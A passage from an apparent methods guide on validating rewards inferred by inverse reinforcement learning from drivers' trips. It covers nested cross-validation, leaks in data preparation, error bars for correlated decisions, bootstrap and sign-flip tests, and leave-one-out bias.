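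The forecast intervals also assume that new groups come from the same population as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues offer a modified method for cases where the populations differ.

### Can a test be too far away?

A reward can be useful even if it fails in a very different environment. The reward inferred for one city's navigation app doesn't need to predict how the app's customers would behave in a donation game. People may also value different things in a new setting. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played an economic game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A reward correctly inferred from the ordinary version could still fail on the gift-giving version.

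This is a good reason to match the test to the claim. But a researcher who claims to have found what drivers value is also predicting what they will do when their actions have different consequences. If that prediction fails, the failure counts against the claim, unless it was caused by the planning model or people's beliefs about the new environment.

The researcher could test the reward on progressively larger changes, first closing one road, then reversing a few streets, and then changing how the car responds to the controls. At each stage, the researcher can measure how much accuracy is lost in the transfer by comparing the transferred reward with a model fitted to some of the new trips. A reward that stays accurate until the controls change could still be useful to the traffic planner, who wants to reverse streets and has no plans to alter the cars.

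## How should tuning and error bars respect the split?

Before testing a reward on new people or new streets, a researcher must choose which features it uses, how strongly to penalize large weights (regularization), when to stop training a neural network, and how many types of driver to allow. Researchers usually try several settings and keep the one that predicts best. If they compare the settings on the test data, the best setting's score will be too high, because it was selected partly for chance variation in those data. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and chance moves each one's test score independently by about 0.02 nats per decision. The best of the ten will score about 0.03 nats above its true level.

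### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses two loops to separate choosing the settings from testing the model. In the outer loop, the researcher sets aside one fold for testing. In the inner loop, they divide the remaining data into folds, score every setting on those folds and pick the best. They then refit the model with that setting on all the remaining data and score it once on the test fold.

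For a demonstrator split of the driving data, each outer fold holds out 4 of the 24 drivers, and the inner loop divides the other 20 into five folds of 4. With ten settings to compare, each outer fold takes 50 inner fits and one refit, so the six outer folds take 306 fits in total, which is a lot for IRL.

Tuning may select different settings in different outer folds, so the outer average measures the performance of the whole procedure, including the tuning. To get a final reward, the researcher runs the inner loop once more on all 24 drivers, then uses the best setting to fit the reward to all their data.

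Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, tested nested cross-validation on records of 41,121 hospital visits. They set aside a fifth of the visits and checked how well each kind of cross-validation predicted a model's performance on them. Nested cross-validation gave less optimistic estimates than using the same folds for both tuning and evaluation, but took more computation.

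### Inner folds at the same level as the outer ones

Nested cross-validation gives a fair score for whatever the inner loop selects, but the inner loop can select poorly if its folds test an easier kind of prediction than the outer folds do.

Suppose again that drivers come in two equally common types, cautious and hurried. A model gives each driver a weight made up of a shared average and a personal deviation, and a penalty pulls the deviations toward zero. For a new driver, the model borrows the weight of a randomly chosen known driver. With enough data, three penalties give these scores in nats per decision:

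| Penalty on personal deviations | Random timesteps held out | Whole drivers held out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.365 | −1.127 |
| Moderate (halves the deviations) | −0.432 | −0.813 |
| Complete (one shared weight) | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Tuning on inner folds of random timesteps selects no penalty, and the outer test on new drivers then gives −1.127. When the inner folds are made of whole drivers, tuning selects the complete penalty and the outer score is −0.693. A researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that shared rewards don't work for new people, even though the tuning caused the low score.

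The inner loop should also compare forecasting rules. If the model averages the known drivers' forecasts instead of using one driver's weight, all three penalties score −0.693 on new drivers, so the choice of penalty no longer matters in this example.

The same problem affects the other settings. Features that identify a driver, such as where that driver's trips usually start, look useful on random timesteps. A neural-network reward can keep improving on held-out timesteps from its training trips after its predictions for new drivers start to get worse, so validating on random timesteps may stop training too late. Extra driver types let a model fit a few more of the known drivers, so tuning on inner folds of trips may select nearly as many types as there are drivers. Kim and colleagues had this kind of mismatch, since they tested on whole held-out layouts but used random transitions (single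 timesteps) for their inner split.

If the outer test gives the model three support trips from each new driver, the inner tests should too. An inner split needs more data to match a crossed outer split. For example, if the outer split leaves 18 people and 4 maps for training, holding out 3 of those people and 1 of those maps gives 225 trips for fitting and only 15 that involve both a new person and a new map.

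### Leaks in data preparation

Test data can also influence a model before fitting begins. Wilimitis and Walsh allow basic cleaning, such as converting data types, on the whole dataset. But they advise using only the training data to decide how to scale variables, fill in missing values and select features, and then applying those decisions to the test data.

Scaling is usually the least harmful of these leaks. If a researcher standardizes speeds using all 24 drivers, the four test drivers barely change the mean. The leak matters more when the held-out map has much faster roads than the others, because someone using the model on a new map wouldn't know its speeds in advance.

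Maps and goals can leak more. If a researcher without an official road map builds one from GPS traces, a quiet back street may appear on it only because a test driver used it. If the researcher lists possible destinations by grouping the endpoints of all trips, the list may include a test driver's home. A feature for each road's popularity can reveal the answer outright. If a test driver was the only person to pass through a junction, the popularity counts there show which road that driver took. Using a map from the city's road authority avoids the first leak, and recomputing goals and popularity within each training set avoids the other two.

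Researchers also leak information when they see the scores before deciding what to exclude. Suppose the 24 drivers' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, and the researcher drops the two worst drivers because they "must have been distracted". The overall average rises by about 0.05 nats even if nothing was wrong with those drivers. A rule such as dropping trips with missing GPS data doesn't cause this problem if the researcher chooses it before scoring any model.

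### How much information is in 36,000 decisions?

A researcher who has avoided these leaks still needs an error bar. The naive standard error is the standard deviation of the decision scores divided by the square root of the number of decisions. It assumes the scores are independent, but some drivers are consistently easier to predict than others.

Suppose P people each make m decisions. Each decision's score has variance σ², two scores from the same person have correlation r, and scores from different people are independent. The sum of one person's scores contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ², so its variance is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r]. Adding up P people and dividing by the square of the total number of decisions gives

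$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{Pm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr]$$

The fraction in front is the naive variance, and the bracket is the variance inflation. In the driving data, m is 1,500. If r is only 0.02, the inflation is 1 + 1,499 × 0.02, or about 31. The 36,000 decisions therefore have an effective sample size of about 1,160, and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 5.6. If the decision scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 nats, the 95% interval should be about ±0.046 nats instead of ±0.008.

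Such a small correlation has a large effect because each person contributes more than a million pairs of decisions. Some pairs, such as neighboring timesteps, are much more strongly correlated than others, and r is the average over all pairs. Leaving gaps between training and test blocks doesn't help here, since the decisions within a test block still depend on one another.

Recording more trips per person helps very little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed P/r, which is 1,200 for these drivers. Doubling everyone's trips would raise it from about 1,160 to 1,180, while doubling the number of people would double it.

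With equal numbers of decisions per person, the researcher doesn't have to estimate r. They can average the scores within each person, take the standard deviation of the 24 averages and divide it by √24.

### What the average score estimates

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, study another dependence between scores, which remains even when the people are independent. Each person is in the test data once and in the training data for the other folds, so scores in different folds can be correlated. The variance of the average score then has three parts, which come from the variance of single scores, the covariance within folds and the covariance between folds. If each fold contains one person and the covariance between folds is zero, this formula reduces to the one above.

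Covariance between folds can matter a lot in small datasets. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 independent observations with 1,000 features, only four of them relevant, and fitted a regularized logistic regression. The usual 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no method can estimate the variance of the cross-validation result without bias from a single run.

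Bates and colleagues also asked whether cross-validation estimates the error of the particular model that the researcher fitted or the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same size. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they proved that the cross-validation score is independent of the fitted model's own error, given the features. A score from a second dataset with the same features but new outcomes would be just as informative about the first model. This supports reading the score as a description of the fitting procedure rather than of one reward, although the proof doesn't cover IRL.

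Bates and colleagues run cross-validation repeatedly on parts of the data to get better intervals. They also call their method nested cross-validation, but they use it to estimate the variance, not to choose settings. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) reports that its intervals covered the true error more often than the usual ones did. With small samples, though, they were too wide and varied from run to run.

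*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that refitting adds almost nothing to the variance in large samples when the model is scored by the same smooth loss it was fitted to minimize. At the minimum, a small change in the parameters barely changes the expected loss, so random variation in the fit has little effect. This is true of logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by log-likelihood, and an IRL model with a few weights is similar. But the result assumes independent units, and 24 drivers may be too few for it to apply, especially to a neural-network reward or a heavily penalized model.

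O'Connell and Speiser also show why K-fold cross-validation is better than drawing test sets at random. K-fold tests every unit equally often. If a researcher instead draws 4 of the 24 drivers at random ten times, about 4 drivers will never be tested, and others will be tested several times. Varoquaux's advice to repeat splits that hold out 10% to 20% of the data therefore works better with repeated K-fold than with independent draws.

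### Comparing two models

To compare two models, the researcher should subtract one model's score from the other's for every decision and calculate r from the differences. An erratic driver lowers both models' scores, and subtraction removes much of that shared variation. Suppose each model's average scores for the 24 drivers have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, and the two sets of averages have a correlation of 0.95. The standard error of the difference is 0.019 nats. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give 0.087. A lead of 0.05 nats is 2.6 standard errors in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

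The differences can also have a higher r than the original scores, for example, if a personalized reward helps some drivers and hurts others at nearly every junction. If r is 0.10 for the differences, the 36,000 decisions count as only about 240 independent ones.

Even a correctly calculated standard error can be too small. Vehtari and Bockting (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, warn that this is likely when there are fewer than 100 observations or when the models' total log scores differ by less than 4 nats. As a cautious check, they suggest doubling the standard error. In one example, they compared models of the energy in primate milk using data on 17 species. The best model beat the runner-up by 3.1 nats with a standard error of 1.1, which put the probability that it was better near 100%. Doubling the standard error lowered that probability to 92%.

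This warning should depend on the number of independent units. In another example, Vehtari and Bockting modeled the reaction times of 18 sleep-deprived people, holding out one reaction time at a time. A model with a trend for each person beat one with a single shared trend by 119 nats, with a standard error of 16. The software gave no warning because the data contained more than 100 reaction times. But the result applies only to those 18 people, and a test on new people would have just 18 independent units.

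### Averaging over decisions or people

When demonstrators contribute different numbers of decisions, as the Arctic ships did, the researcher has to choose whether to average over decisions or over demonstrators. Suppose 20 commuters make 500 decisions each and score −0.60 nats per decision, and 4 taxi drivers make 5,000 each and score −0.30. The average over decisions is −0.40, because the taxi drivers make two-thirds of them, while the average over all 24 drivers is −0.55. The first estimates the score for a randomly chosen decision on these roads, and the second for a randomly chosen driver.

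The choice also affects precision. For an average over decisions, m in the variance inflation becomes the sum of the squares of each person's number of decisions, divided by the total number of decisions. Here m is 3,500, so with r = 0.02, the 30,000 decisions count as about 420 independent ones. For an average over people, they count as about 1,100, because the four taxi drivers no longer dominate the average.

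A paired bootstrap that resamples whole drivers gives an interval for either average. The researcher saves every driver's held-out scores under both models, draws 24 drivers at random with replacement, and computes the average difference between the models for that draw. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of these averages is the interval. Each draw must include all of a selected driver's decisions, because resampling single decisions would reproduce the naive standard error.

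Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few units. If the average differences are roughly normal, a 95% bootstrap interval should be about 8% wider with 24 drivers and about 44% wider with 6 maps.

If the prediction target is future trips by the same 24 people, the researcher keeps all the people and resamples sessions within each person. If the target is trips by new people, the researcher resamples people.

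### When decisions share both people and maps

In the driving data, two decisions can be related because the same person made them or because they took place on the same map. Suppose the correlation is r_P for decisions that share only a person, r_M for decisions that share only a map, and the sum of the two for decisions that share both. With P people, M maps and N decisions in a balanced design, the variance is approximately

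$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) \approx \sigma^2\left(\frac{r_P}{P}+\frac{r_M}{M}+\frac{1-r_P-r_M}{N}\right)$$

If both correlations are 0.02, the effective sample size falls from about 1,160 to about 240. The maps contribute four times as much variance as the drivers because there are only six maps. Doubling the number of drivers would raise the effective sample size to about 265, while doubling the number of maps would raise it to about 400.

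A bootstrap can reflect variation across both people and maps by drawing people and maps separately and keeping the trips that belong to a drawn person and a drawn map. The resulting intervals tend to be somewhat too wide, but resampling people alone would treat the six maps as the only ones that mattered.

With so few maps, a sign-flip test can't give a very small p-value. The test uses the average difference between two models on each map. If the models are equally good and chance is equally likely to favor either, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Six maps have 2⁶, or 64, combinations of signs. Even if one model wins on every map, two of those combinations are at least as extreme as the result: the observed one and its exact opposite. A two-sided test therefore can't give a p-value below 2/64, or 0.031. With five maps the limit is 0.063, so no result could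 reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Recording more trips or more drivers on the same maps doesn't change these limits.

### Tests that treat folds as independent

The sign-flip test also assumes that the differences are independent, which isn't quite true when each map's score comes from a model trained on the other five. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found that of 210 studies in leading journals that compared models across folds, 204 used a test that assumes independence.

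Zeng and colleagues measured the consequences by simulating comparisons between equally good models. With ten folds, the common paired t-test found a significant difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%. When they repeated the cross-validation 30 times with new folds and treated all 300 results as independent, the rate rose to 77%. Repeating cross-validation steadies the average score but doesn't add data. In one dataset, using single observations instead of fold averages as the units raised the false-positive rate for a single run from 24% to 38%. A paired permutation test, which is similar to flipping signs, also gave too many false positives.

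O'Connell and Speiser's result for log-likelihood may not help much in comparing two models that predict almost equally well. Most of the ordinary variation cancels out in the difference between their scores, so the small effects of refitting can become important.

As a remedy, Zeng and colleagues repeatedly divide the data into two random halves and run cross-validation separately in each. The halves share no data, so the difference between their results shows how much the result varies by chance. This kept false positives near 5% in almost all their simulations. Dividing the driving data by driver would put 12 drivers in each half, so every model would train on fewer than 12 people, which may be too few for a reward with many parameters.

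### Leaving out one unit at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation gives each model as much training data as possible, but it can produce misleading scores. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe how removing one unit shifts the average of the rest away from that unit's value. Suppose a researcher predicts each of 24 drivers' share of safe routes to be the average share among the other 23. The higher a driver's own share, the lower the average of the others, so the predictions have a correlation of exactly −1 with the true shares.

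Austin and colleagues found the same effect in random data, where logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23 under leave-one-out instead of the expected 0.5. The bias is largest for strongly regularized models because their predictions are close to the training average, so leave-one-out can lead researchers to choose too little regularization. The bias also persisted in nested cross-validation when the outer loop left out one unit at a time. Austin and colleagues correct it by removing one more unit from each training set, with the opposite label to the held-out unit. Across four published medical analyses, this raised the AUC by only 0.005 to 0.021.

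The problem arises when a score compares predictions from different folds, as AUC does. Held-out log-likelihood scores each prediction separately and then averages the results. If drivers are independent, leaving out one driver at a time gives an unbiased estimate for models trained on 23 drivers.

The score from any single dataset can still be misleading. If a sample contains 12 cautious and 12 hurried drivers, a model with one shared weight scores −0.719 nats per decision under leave-one-driver-out, but such models trained on 23 randomly chosen drivers would average −0.706 on new people. The leave-one-driver-out score tends to be too high when a sample has many more drivers of one type.

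A reply in *Recent paper* (2025), a discussion on the forum for the statistics software Stan, makes a similar point. It says the bias has long been known and is smaller for log scores than for yes-or-no classifications. It also says that two models fitted to the same data are likely to have similar biases, which mostly cancel when the models are compared. Any remaining bias is probably much smaller than the uncertainty of the comparison, according to the reply, but this is based on the writer's experience, not extensive simulations.

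For held-out log-likelihood, distributional bias is a weak reason to avoid leaving out one driver at a time. O'Connell and Speiser find that, under reasonable conditions, leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any K-fold scheme. Computation is the larger obstacle for IRL. When comparing ten settings, nested cross-validation takes 5,544 fits if both loops leave out one driver at a time, but 306 if each fold holds out four drivers.
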